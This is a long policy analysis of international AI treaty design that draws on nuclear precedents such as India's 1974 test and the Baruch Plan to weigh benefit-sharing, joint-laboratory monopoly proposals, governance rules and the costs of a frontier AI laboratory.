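Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements of many kinds, and more than twenty countries in the data signed agreements on nuclear power without ever starting to build a power reactor. Miller counted only power reactors. A small training project or research reactor passes on knowledge without attracting much attention or making the recipient depend on imports, whereas a power station attracts attention and creates that dependence. If that explanation is correct, the safest aid keeps the recipient visible and dependent, but governments seeking technological independence like that kind of aid least.

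The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* also finds the near-term threat from reactor exports "far from clear", partly because all but three states have joined the NPT. Civilian aid did contribute to a bomb in India, one of those three.

### India's test of 1974

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement gave no one a right to inspect it. India built its own plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel, and in May 1974 it exploded a device made with that plutonium. India called the test a "peaceful" nuclear explosion, a claim that was more plausible then than it sounds now because the NPT provided for peaceful explosions.

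Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India but could not take the reactor back, and India kept it running until 2010. According to NTI, India's nuclear test convinced many American officials that they needed major new controls. They led the effort to found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common rules. In 1978, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required countries that wanted American nuclear exports to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves. The suppliers' group adopted the same condition in 1992.

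Three drafting errors made the Indian case possible, and an AI treaty could repeat each of them. The agreement did not define "peaceful", and several AI drafts likewise do not define "safe" or "beneficial". It relied on a promise and did not require inspections. It also covered the supplied reactor but not the Indian plant that extracted weapons material from the reactor's spent fuel. An AI clause that monitored only donated chips would have the same gap, because a recipient could use the donated chips for its hospitals and move its own chips to a secret training run.

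The case also makes Miller's results less reassuring for drafters. Miller excludes research reactors, and a research reactor supplied the plutonium for India's first test.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

AI is a harder case than nuclear energy when the concern is misuse of existing models. A state with a dangerous model may need only computers to run it, while a state with a civilian reactor still has to obtain weapons-grade material and design a bomb.

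The comparison is closer for training new models above a compute threshold, where chips correspond to weapons-grade material. The supply of chips is concentrated, like that of reactor fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries operated nuclear power programmes but only twelve produced fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

Hosted access makes a recipient even more dependent than imported fuel does, because a provider can cut off a hosted model within minutes, while a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already loaded. But drafters cannot use the nuclear figures to estimate how likely a given AI transfer is to end badly, because the figures come from about fifteen new weapons programmes in half a century and concern a technology that is much harder to copy than AI. The figures are more useful as evidence that visibility and dependence can restrain a recipient.

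### What a recipient keeps after leaving

Chips that a recipient owns keep working after it leaves the treaty, and they can train models as well as run them. Suppose a treaty fund gives a country 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices, to run public services. Scher and colleagues' estimate for 16 H100s implies that 1,000 could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper threshold in MIRI's draft, in about twelve days. In about eight months, they could perform as much computation as was used to train GPT-4. This assumes that the recipient can connect the chips as efficiently as in the smaller cluster, which takes equipment and skill. A drafter could therefore require the fund to supply chips with connections too slow for large training runs.

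When access to cloud computing ends, the recipient keeps only the models it has trained and downloaded. Dennis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of access. In one, customers get direct virtual use of the hardware, which suits advanced developers. In the other, they work through tools that the provider has set up, which suits people building applications. The second kind is enough for most ministries and gives customers less freedom to train something unexpected.

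A treaty cannot take back training once people have received it. Fuhrmann's finding on scientists suggests taking this risk seriously, but much depends on what the training covers. A course on testing a model in Swahili is little help to someone who wants to train a dangerous one, but a year spent running large training jobs helps a great deal. Trained people may also take their skills to a country that the treaty body never assessed. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. A joint laboratory would face the same problem whenever its researchers went home.

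Knowledge of how to train models efficiently is the hardest benefit to contain, because a recipient can keep it and freely pass it on. It also directly weakens the treaty's restraint, since a method that halves the computation needed for a given level of ability helps a state at the threshold as much as doubling the threshold would. Dennis and colleagues think research on training with less data is promising for poorer countries, because it lowers the cost of entry and leading companies want it too. Under a treaty that caps training, the same research would let every party get closer to what the cap is meant to prevent. Methods for adapting a small model to a new language are safer to teach than methods for training a large one.

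When a provider closes a customer's account for a hosted AI model, the former customer keeps only the answers it has already received. But it can use those answers to train another model, a process called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released six smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its large R1 model. This training made the smaller models much better at mathematics and programming.

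In the previous section's example, each party could make 250 million requests a year, about 300 times the number of examples DeepSeek used. A usage limit would therefore do little to prevent distillation. Even so, the copy usually falls short of the original, and DeepSeek started from models that were already capable. A provider can also make distillation harder by withholding the model's detailed reasoning, which is especially useful for training, and by looking for accounts whose questions resemble a training set more than a clinic's work. A treaty should forbid recipients to train general-purpose models on the answers, while allowing them to build narrow tools.

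A state that leaves the treaty keeps any model weights it has received and can still train away the model's safeguards. Developers now plan for this. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, assuming attackers would try the same. That version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its high-risk level. Models have become far stronger since then, but a treaty body should still follow this procedure and test a model with its safeguards removed before clearing its weights for supply.

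Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start is a more durable protection. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The filtered models resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and they showed no measurable loss of unrelated ability. They could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, so filtering protects less against attackers who already have that information. It would probably also work less well for hacking, which draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

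A model on a supervised machine stops working when the recipient leaves the treaty if it needs an electronic key that the provider renews regularly. But if a determined government can get the weights off the machine, it can keep using the model. The treaty body should therefore place on such machines only models whose theft the parties could tolerate.

### What refusing to share would cost

Refusing to share a technology also has risks, because a state that cannot buy it may build it in a form other states cannot influence. French officials chose reactors that could produce weapons-grade plutonium without foreign supplies, so other states had little leverage when France decided to build a bomb. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed. In 1983 the CIA reported no identifiable Iraqi weapons programme and judged that getting a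 bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a reactor from abroad, but Iraq was pursuing enrichment instead.

Some American politicians want every recipient of nuclear technology to promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Miller advises against demanding this publicly, because customers would turn to Russia, which does not ask for it, and the United States would lose influence over their nuclear programmes. An AI treaty with very strict conditions could likewise push governments towards suppliers outside the treaty, or towards open-weight models that nobody supervises.

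The strength of this argument depends on the recipient. France or India could respond to a refusal by putting more money into their own developers. A country with no developers could not build a frontier model, and would probably download a model instead. For that country, hosted access is clearly safer than a download because the provider can oversee it, as long as the hosted model is not much more dangerous than the one the country could download.

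Suppliers can also use price to steer recipients towards the safer option. In the early 1960s the United States kept enriched uranium cheap partly so that countries would choose reactors that depended on it and came with inspections. A treaty could similarly make hosted access free or nearly free and charge full price for chips.

This strategy can harm recipients. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit-sharing to pressure weaker ones into policies against their interests. A supplier that can cut off access to stop a dangerous use can also do so to punish a vote it dislikes at the United Nations. Closer monitoring can produce false alarms, as the overestimates in Miller's data show. A recipient that expects coercion or false alarms will start looking for a model of its own, which would defeat the strategy's purpose. The treaty therefore has to limit the grounds for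 cutting off supply as carefully as it limits what recipients may do.

### A checklist for ranking benefits by risk

Dennis and colleagues suggest starting immediately with low-risk options, such as digital infrastructure and applications for development goals, and discussing more ambitious ones in the meantime. Drafters need a finer ranking, which these questions provide. A benefit that passes the first question needs no further checks.

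1. What is the worst thing a hostile government could do with the benefit after removing every safeguard? If the answer is nothing serious, share it freely.
2. How much does it add to what the recipient can already buy or download?
3. What would still work the day after the recipient left the treaty, and for how long?
4. What else would the recipient need for the dangerous use, and does it have that already or receive it under another clause?
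5. Would the supplier notice misuse early enough to stop it?
6. Could the recipient pass the benefit on to others?

The table applies the questions to a typical recipient state with no frontier developers, starting with the lowest risk. The order is a judgement and would change for a state that already had large data centres.

| Benefit | What the recipient keeps | Sensible condition |
|---|---|---|
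| Narrow tools, such as a crop-disease model, and tests in local languages | Everything, with little potential for harm | None |
| Training in using and testing models | Skills of little use for dangerous training | None |
| Hosted access to a vetted model | Past answers, and any model trained on them | Monitoring; no training of general-purpose models on the answers |
| Cloud computing | Models already trained and downloaded | A running total of each customer's computation |
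| Chips | Hardware that can train new models for years | Inspection of all the recipient's large clusters; a lease that ends on withdrawal |
| Methods for training large models | Knowledge that it can use and pass on indefinitely | Share only what does not help anyone approach the threshold |
| Weights of a strong general-purpose model | The whole model, without its safeguards if it chooses | Supply only if the model is tolerable with its safeguards removed |

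A drafter also has to check the package as a whole, because the fourth question can change the ranking. A thousand chips, experience with large training jobs and a detailed account of training methods might each look acceptable in a separate programme, but together they would give a state leaving the treaty most of what it needs to train a model above the threshold.

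## Choosing the mandate of a joint laboratory

Unlike the other benefits a treaty can offer, a joint laboratory can also implement the treaty's restraints. If only the laboratory may train the most capable models, a state that joins gives up its own frontier programme and receives a share in a common one.

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ on what the laboratory would do. It could provide computing power for ordinary science, or do only safety research. It could also build frontier models, either while companies and governments continue to build their own (a coexistence design) or with the sole right to build them (a monopoly design). Only a monopoly restricts other developers by itself, so a treaty that gives the laboratory any other mandate needs a separate article on restraint.

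Belfield finds CERN a good comparison on cost but a poor one on security. European states pooled their money because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any small country, and computing clusters for frontier AI are also becoming too expensive. But particle physics has few military uses, so rivals can work on it together, whereas members of an AI laboratory would have good reason to steal its models.

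### Shared science and safety research

The least demanding mandate is ordinary science. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2022) proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute with its own laboratory at an established academic institution. Brookings' *AI cooperation on the ground* describes a February 2022 roundtable where participants considered joint projects on climate change, public health, sharing data without exposing private details, and measuring economic growth.

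Little of this work requires a frontier model, so governments can agree to it without agreeing on limits. That makes it a weak bargaining tool, since states can also get joint research through the World AI Cooperation Organization without accepting any restraint. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* proposes putting research first. That order would give states access to the laboratory before anyone asked them to accept restraint.

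A laboratory limited to safety research comes closer to the purpose of a treaty. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues outline would bring together leading researchers, engineers and large computing resources, and study companies' models with their agreement. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that a CERN for AI could broker access to such models so that researchers could compare their safety, bias and robustness.

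Companies may refuse to give a joint laboratory access to their models, because researchers who study a model closely might copy its weights or work out how to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues suggest giving researchers the access each task requires. Testers can often work through a programming interface, while researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights but may not need the newest model. The laboratory could also draw safety experts away from the companies that build the riskiest systems, though joint appointments might partly prevent this.

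Safety findings do little to persuade a state to join, because outsiders could read most of them too. The laboratory would have to publish them, since they protect people best if every developer can use them. Some findings would be dangerous to publish, so even a safety-only mandate needs a rule on what to withhold. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) gives the example of a method that achieves the same ability with a smaller model whose workings nobody understands. Other developers could apply the method to the largest models and make them much more capable.

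### Frontier models beside other developers

The Frontier AI Collaborative, also proposed by Ho and colleagues, could develop frontier models or acquire them from companies, and then supply them to members. In one of their more speculative suggestions, states would receive membership and safe technology in return for stricter regulation or limits on military AI. If a neutral group also had strong models, falling behind would be less disastrous for any one state, which could reduce the pressure to race. The Collaborative could use its models to repair flaws in critical software and to study new threats before they spread.

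Those uses require models near the frontier, which are also the most dangerous to share. Ho and colleagues suggest excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admitting only states that have already joined the system of limits. The second rule suits a treaty better because a state can meet it by choosing to join, while the first could lead to disputes about a state's intentions.

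Proposals differ most on whether to include China. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that the race for AI supremacy is misguided and that both countries would do best by jointly backing the world's best AI laboratory. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of espionage, and instead proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading Western companies. This partnership would follow the model of the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share costs and receive different levels of access.

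The partnership would grow in five phases. Governments would first agree on a pilot and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips, since companies would already have ordered the current one. They would then train a frontier model and give members access to it. If that went well, they would buy each new generation of chips and repeat the process. In the fourth phase, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects, and in the fifth it would reach agreements with adversaries.

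The fourth phase would turn coexistence into something close to a monopoly without banning anyone. Chip makers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, which could pass them on after training its model. Companies could join the partnership, build on its models or train smaller ones of their own. However, without a compute threshold, a company with enough money could still link many older chips and train a very large model, so control over chip sales would give the partnership a lead but not a guaranteed monopoly.

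Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a national one on seven criteria. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding an adversarial race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. Belfield does not rank a project that includes China, so the ranking cannot show that an allied project would be more peaceful than one that includes China.

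The partnership would work best as an inducement to allies that have something the United States needs, such as the Netherlands with its chip-making machines or Canada with its cheap electricity. China would get some reassurance, because having many partners would make it harder to hide a training run or plan a surprise attack. But the partnership would also keep China away from the best chips, so China seems to have little reason to accept limits on its own developers in return.

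### The drafted monopoly clauses

Three proposals would reserve a range of AI development for a joint laboratory. The figures for Tolga Bilge's TAISC draft treaty come from *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

| Proposal | Only the laboratory may develop | Nobody may develop |
|---|---|---|
| TAISC, Joint AI Safety Laboratory | Models above 10²³ FLOP | Models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| MAGIC | Models above 10²⁴ FLOP | No fixed ceiling, but the laboratory stops if it cannot prove its models safe |
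| CIGI, joint AI laboratory | AI of "tolerable" risk | AI of "unacceptable" risk |

The upper limit for TAISC's laboratory would be 250 times its lower limit. GPT-4 falls just below the upper limit, so the laboratory could have trained that model but not one much larger. The laboratory would also study safety and alignment.

MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatories would require cloud companies to block any other training run above the threshold, and would restrict exports of AI chips to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues want constant oversight by a body that can abort a run. They argue that testing finished models is not enough, because a dangerous ability might appear during training.

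The laboratory would start with models of about GPT-4's level and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable. Otherwise it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would probably be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientific results cost almost nothing to copy, so every member could have them. General-purpose systems would come later, and members would then have to divide much larger economic gains.

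Under MAGIC, any country could join the moratorium, but only selected experts could take part in the research. Hausenloy and colleagues think states would still join for the economic benefits and the added safety. A small country would therefore immediately give up its right to train large models, while the benefits it received in return would depend on research that might stop for years.

The plan from the Canadian think tank CIGI (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) goes further by confining both the development and the use of "tolerable" systems to the joint laboratory, and only for shared global priorities. A company could not sell such a model even if the laboratory had trained it. A political council, advised by a technical agency, would authorise each system if the potential benefits justified the risk.

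A clause that defines the band by risk doesn't go out of date when training methods improve, but somebody has to estimate a system's risk before it exists. Cass-Beggs and colleagues recommend using the most conservative reasonable estimate, which would put more systems under the laboratory's control whenever experts disagreed. For comparison, they note that regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage at a nuclear plant to be below one in 10,000 a year. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an AI model with any confidence. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), a later CIGI paper, discusses design considerations for such a laboratory.

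A treaty can also permit exceptions without creating a laboratory. Under Article IV of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, two thirds of the Executive Council can authorise specific training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's supervision. The developer keeps its own project. This arrangement is much easier to set up than a joint laboratory, but it gives other parties no stake in the result.

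### Monopoly against coexistence

The main argument for a monopoly is that competition makes developers neglect safety, because one that spends an extra year on it loses to one that doesn't. A single laboratory has no such rival, and every member shares in its success. A monopoly also simplifies verification, since inspectors who find a large training run elsewhere know at once that it is illegal.

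An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose that five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that a joint laboratory, working more carefully, has a 1% chance. If the risks are independent, the totals are:

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one catastrophe in the year |
|---|---|
| Five competing developers | 9.6% |
| Five developers and the joint laboratory | 10.5% |
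| Joint laboratory alone | 1.0% |

The middle row illustrates the objection that a coexisting laboratory just adds another developer to the race. But its research could also make the other developers safer. If it reduced each developer's risk from 2% to below about 1.8%, the total risk would be lower than without the laboratory. That reduction is modest, so the objection is not decisive against a laboratory that shares its safety findings. The objection is much stronger if the laboratory's arrival makes the others hurry.

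Assuming that the developers' risks are independent strengthens the case for a monopoly. If all five developers use similar methods and would fail for the same reason, the total risk from them is closer to 2% than to 9.6%, and a monopoly reduces it much less. The most serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to build very powerful AI safely, and making the laboratory international does not solve that problem.

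Critics can object that if a model is safe enough for the laboratory to build, governments will ask why they may not build it too, and if it isn't, the laboratory should not build it either. CIGI's tiers partly answer this objection, because the "tolerable" band is meant for systems that a careful developer could handle but a hurried one might not. Whether any systems fall in that band is an empirical question. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that if capabilities advance quickly without reliable methods of control, even the joint laboratory would have to hold back.

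Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three authors, also drafted the global compute cap treaty, which bans systems above the cap and makes no exception for a consortium. Leaving out that exception avoids the dilemma but removes what Hausenloy and colleagues regard as a core incentive for states to join.

A monopoly also concentrates power. Whoever gained control of the laboratory, whether a government, a faction of its staff or a thief, would have no rival with comparable AI. Belfield estimates that merging companies into the allied partnership would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, though rising costs are already reducing it. If other developers remain, they can notice a mistake, try another method or resist an abuse. A theft, a deadlock among members or a poor choice of research approach would also do less damage.

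Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that centralising research could slow it down. As an alternative, they propose a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would protect against committing all research to a mistaken direction. It would offer less protection against political capture if one body still controlled all the laboratories, and it would create more sites vulnerable to theft.

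Letting a joint laboratory coexist with other frontier developers is easier to agree on than giving it a monopoly, because frontier states and their companies give up less. For the same reason, coexistence achieves less unless the treaty also limits what everyone may train. It seems the better choice for a treaty that permits frontier training under licence, because the licence can address racing between developers while the laboratory gives other states a stake. If a treaty forbids frontier training, a monopoly makes sense only as the way to resume that training later.

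### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments once negotiated seriously over an international monopoly on a dangerous technology. The Acheson–Lilienthal report on atomic energy, which a committee produced for the US State Department in March 1946, concluded that inspectors could not reliably police a dangerous activity that every nation was free to carry out. It therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all the dangerous steps, from uranium mines to the plants making bomb material, and would license safer uses to states. Under this plan, a national enrichment plant would be a violation whatever its stated purpose, just as a large training run outside MAGIC would be.

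Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations that June. He had added a rule that no state could use a veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks before establishing detailed controls.

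At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a proposal inspired mainly by the plan, says the plan nearly achieved its goal. The vote gives that impression, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which could also block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

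The order of steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after those bombs were gone, American scientists would have known how to build more. Soviet leaders also expected the authority to have a pro-Western majority, and without a veto they could not have stopped it from punishing them. The United States did not trust a ban without inspection. Stalin had already made the bomb a priority, so a better draft might also have failed.

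An AI monopoly would face the same problem of who goes first, but the gap between the two leading states is smaller. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, whereas the first Soviet nuclear test came four years after the first American one. Both countries also have working models and large clusters to hand over, so they could transfer matching shares on the same dates. Each country would still have its engineers' knowledge. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so a race could resume within half a year if the monopoly collapsed.

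The Baruch Plan is a closer comparison for a monopoly on frontier AI than the Montreal Protocol, the precedent Hausenloy and colleagues prefer to cite. The protocol phased out chemicals for which industry could develop substitutes, and it left the companies in business. A monopoly on frontier AI would take away a product that customers want and that its makers regard as their future.

### What a monopoly would have to take over now

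The thresholds in the drafts were low when they were written, and developers have since far exceeded them. The table shows each model's training compute as a multiple of the limit, using figures from Belfield that include a 2024 projection for the generation of models expected around 2025.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | TAISC, laboratory only (10²³) | MAGIC, laboratory only (10²⁴) | TAISC, total ban (2.5 × 10²⁵) |
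|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 3 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 200 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 4 × 10²⁵ | 400 | 40 | 1.6 |
| Projected 2025 generation | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 4 to 40 |

Developers now seldom publish how much compute they used to train their best models. If the leading models of late 2026 used even 10²⁶ FLOP, the low end of the projection, they exceed MAGIC's threshold by a factor of 100 and TAISC's ceiling by a factor of four. In that case, TAISC would bar even the joint laboratory from training a successor to them.

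The laboratory would have to take over the frontier training programmes of every leading American and Chinese developer. It would need many of their researchers and either their clusters or new ones of similar size, which Belfield put at about 100,000 H100 chips for the projected 2025 generation. MAGIC's plan to begin by experimenting with the largest existing models also requires the companies to hand over weights they guard as trade secrets.

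Smaller developers would lose projects too. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s perform 10²³ operations in about ten weeks, so TAISC's monopoly would cover work that a university department could do. For MAGIC's higher threshold, Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough computing power to train a leading model. But Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. MAGIC would lower its threshold in response, which would bring a larger number of ordinary projects under the laboratory's control.

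A treaty cannot give a joint laboratory sole possession of a model whose weights are already public. Meta released the weights of its largest Llama 3 model, which exceeds all three numerical limits in the table, and people around the world have copies. A treaty can still restrict the chips needed to run or retrain such a model on a large scale.

A separate drafting question is whether the restrictions cover existing products. MAGIC's moratorium applies to new training runs, so companies could presumably keep selling the models they have. CIGI's clause also restricts use. If its scientific commission judged today's best models to be of "tolerable" rather than "manageable" risk, their developers would have to withdraw them from sale, which would affect millions of customers.

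A drafter could avoid much of this by setting the compute threshold above existing models, say at 10²⁷ FLOP. Companies would keep their products, and the laboratory would take over only future, larger projects. But everyone could then keep training models at levels that TAISC and MIRI treat as too dangerous for anyone.

The alternative is to start with a ban that also binds the laboratory, and to give the laboratory the sole right to exceed the ban's limits only if safety methods improve. Finke considers a single global project as one possible condition for relaxing limits on AI. The following clause starts with such a ban, where "T" is the treaty's upper compute threshold.

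1. No party shall permit the training of a model above T, and the laboratory shall observe the same limit.
2. The laboratory shall conduct safety research and provide parties with computing power for science below T.
3. If the parties find that agreed safety tests have been met, the laboratory alone may train models above T, up to a higher limit that they set at the same time.
4. Parties may continue to use models trained before the treaty entered into force, unless the treaty body finds a specific model too dangerous.

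Under this clause, the laboratory would not have to take over the whole industry at the start, and it would not race anyone. A state that joined early would get research and computing time at once, and a claim on the frontier models if the laboratory built them. That claim is worth less than immediate access because the tests in paragraph 3 might never be met. For a frontier state, the clause is still a ban, and the laboratory does little to compensate for it.

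## Governing, financing and securing the laboratory

A state that gives up its own frontier programme for a share in a joint laboratory needs assurance that the laboratory will be finished, that its vote will count and that no other member will take the models for itself. CERN, ITER and Intelsat offer tested rules. Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001, ran a global network of communications satellites. ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has the most relevant membership because the United States, China and Russia all belong to it.

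### Votes and payments in three founding texts

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each state one vote and divides costs by national income. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires unanimity on the largest decisions and fixes each member's share in advance. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1971) tied each member's votes to its investment, and its investment to how much it used the satellites.

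| | CERN | ITER | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | One per state | Weighted by contribution where consensus fails | By investment, at most 40% for one governor |
| Approving the budget | Two thirds of the members voting | Unanimity on the total for each phase | Four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Who pays | Members, by net national income | Europe almost half, six others equal shares | Members, by share of use |
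| New members | Every member must agree | Every member must agree | States in the International Telecommunication Union that wish to invest |
| Leaving | Possible once the convention was seven years old | Possible after ten years, but never for the host | Three months' notice |

CERN's council can reduce a member state's contribution if its income per head is low. Candidates for membership can start by paying part of the full contribution. Romania owed 35% for 2011, according to CERN. But a state that joins late must also pay towards equipment the others have already bought, which lowers their contributions. An AI laboratory would need a similar charge for late joiners, because otherwise each government would do best to let the others take the early risk.

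Intelsat's members got their capital back, with compensation for its use, because it sold a service. A laboratory that sold hosted access to its models could do the same. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the research organisation Forethought prefers Intelsat to CERN as a model for this reason. It expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people are paid for, to have mainly commercial uses rather than scientific or military ones.

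### Why ITER took longer and cost more

When the parties signed the ITER agreement in November 2006, they expected the reactor to cost about €5 billion and to start operating in 2016, according to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*. By 2010 the estimate had reached about €15 billion. A timeline in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* shows the date for first plasma, a brief test with heated gas, slipping to 2019, then 2020, then 2025. In 2024 ITER dropped that test and moved the start of research to 2034. *ITER's new project baseline*, from the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM, puts the extra cost at €5 billion.

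The machine that starts in 2034 should be much more complete than the one planned for 2025, so comparing the two dates overstates the latest delay. Compared with the 2016 plan, the machine is due to reach full magnetic energy three years later and to operate with its intended fuel four years later, in 2039.

ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) attributes the delays to the pandemic, the difficulty of making components for the first time, poor quality control and overoptimistic planning. It doesn't list the treaty as a cause, but the treaty's rules on contributions made such problems harder to fix. Members contribute mostly parts, which their own industries make under seven national or regional procurement offices called Domestic Agencies. According to *ITER Status of In-Kind Procurement* (2015), a set of slides from the In-Kind Contributions Workshop, parts and other in-kind contributions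 made up 84% of the total, and members did not report what they had actually spent.

ITER's director-general can reject a bad part but does not run the office that ordered it. If one member delivers late, the others' parts have to wait, and ITER cannot move the work to another member without the consent of those concerned. An outside review found ITER's leadership weak and its relations with the Domestic Agencies poor, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*. The director-general who took over in 2015 wrote in ITER's annual report that the "complex in-kind procurement system" called for a new kind of organisation. The rules probably caused part of the delay, but nobody can say how much because no comparable reactor has been built under different rules.

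The same rules have also held the project together. Each government spends most of its contribution at home, and a state that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. Russia stayed in after invading Ukraine in 2022. Assembly is now progressing, and workers installed the last of six large magnet modules in June 2026, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). Funding is less certain. The council has approved costs only to the end of 2028, and even that depends on the member governments, according to ITER's director-general (Barabaschi, 2025).

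An AI laboratory could not survive delays like these. A reactor magnet still works after five years in storage, but a chip stored that long is nearly worthless for frontier training. Members should therefore pool cash for chips and let the laboratory buy them. Land, buildings and electricity lose value much more slowly, so a host could reasonably contribute those in kind.

### What a frontier laboratory would cost

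Belfield expects that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would be possible by 2030 if past growth continues, would need a data centre with tens of millions of H100-equivalents and total investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) puts the cost of the largest training run at $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

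A laboratory starting now could be smaller. The table below shows the cost of one with a million H100-equivalents, ten times what Belfield projected for the 2025 generation of models. Scher and colleagues' figures for small clusters imply that such a laboratory could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about twelve days, though a large cluster would lose some efficiency. The chip price of about $31,000 is from 2025. The power figure assumes 10 kilowatts for every eight chips, plus 20% more for cooling. The other unit costs are assumed round numbers, and salaries are the most uncertain because the laboratory would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

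| Item | Assumption | To buy | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 million, replaced every four years | $31.0 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Networking and storage | A quarter of the chip cost, replaced every four years | $7.8 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Buildings and power equipment | 1,500 megawatts at $12 million each, used for 15 years | $18.0 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Electricity | 1,500 megawatts all year at $75 per megawatt-hour | | $1.0 billion |
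| Staff | 2,000 people at $1 million each | | $2.0 billion |
| Total | | $56.8 billion | $13.9 billion |

Hardware makes up about 70% of the yearly cost, so the replacement cycle affects the total more than anything else in the table. If the laboratory replaced its chips and networking every two years to keep up with companies, it would cost nearly $24 billion a year. A laboratory for safety research and ordinary science, with 100,000 chips and 500 staff, would cost about $1.7 billion a year on the same assumptions. Governments could start with this smaller laboratory and decide later whether to expand it.

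Existing joint facilities are much smaller. JUPITER, a supercomputer jointly funded by the European Union and Germany, opened at Jülich in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, about one-fortieth as many as the laboratory in the table. Its budget of about €500 million includes several years of operation. Scientists and companies use it to train AI models, among other things.

### One budget under two rules

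Suppose the United States, China, four middle powers and four poorer states share a budget of $14 billion a year. Each of the ten states has its own seat on the governing board. The national incomes below are rounded, and the shares of use are invented.

| | National income | Pays, CERN rule | Votes, CERN rule | Share of use | Pays, Intelsat rule | Votes, Intelsat rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
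| United States | $30 trillion | $6.0 billion | 10% | 50% | $7.0 billion | 40% |
| China | $20 trillion | $4.0 billion | 10% | 30% | $4.2 billion | 31.1% |
| Each middle power | $4 trillion | $0.8 billion | 10% | 4% | $0.56 billion | 5.1% |
| Each poorer state | $1 trillion | $0.2 billion | 10% | 1% | $0.14 billion | 2.1% |

Under the CERN rule, seven of the ten states can adopt the budget. The eight smaller members could therefore pass a budget against the wishes of the United States and China, which would pay 71% of it. CERN's members have accepted this risk, but they are European states doing pure science. Congress seems unlikely to pay $6 billion a year for one vote in ten on frontier AI.

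CERN's council may also cap any member's share, which might reassure the largest payer. If the laboratory set a cap of 25%, the United States and China would each pay $3.5 billion. The other eight members would have to cover the remaining $7 billion, raising each one's bill by 75%.

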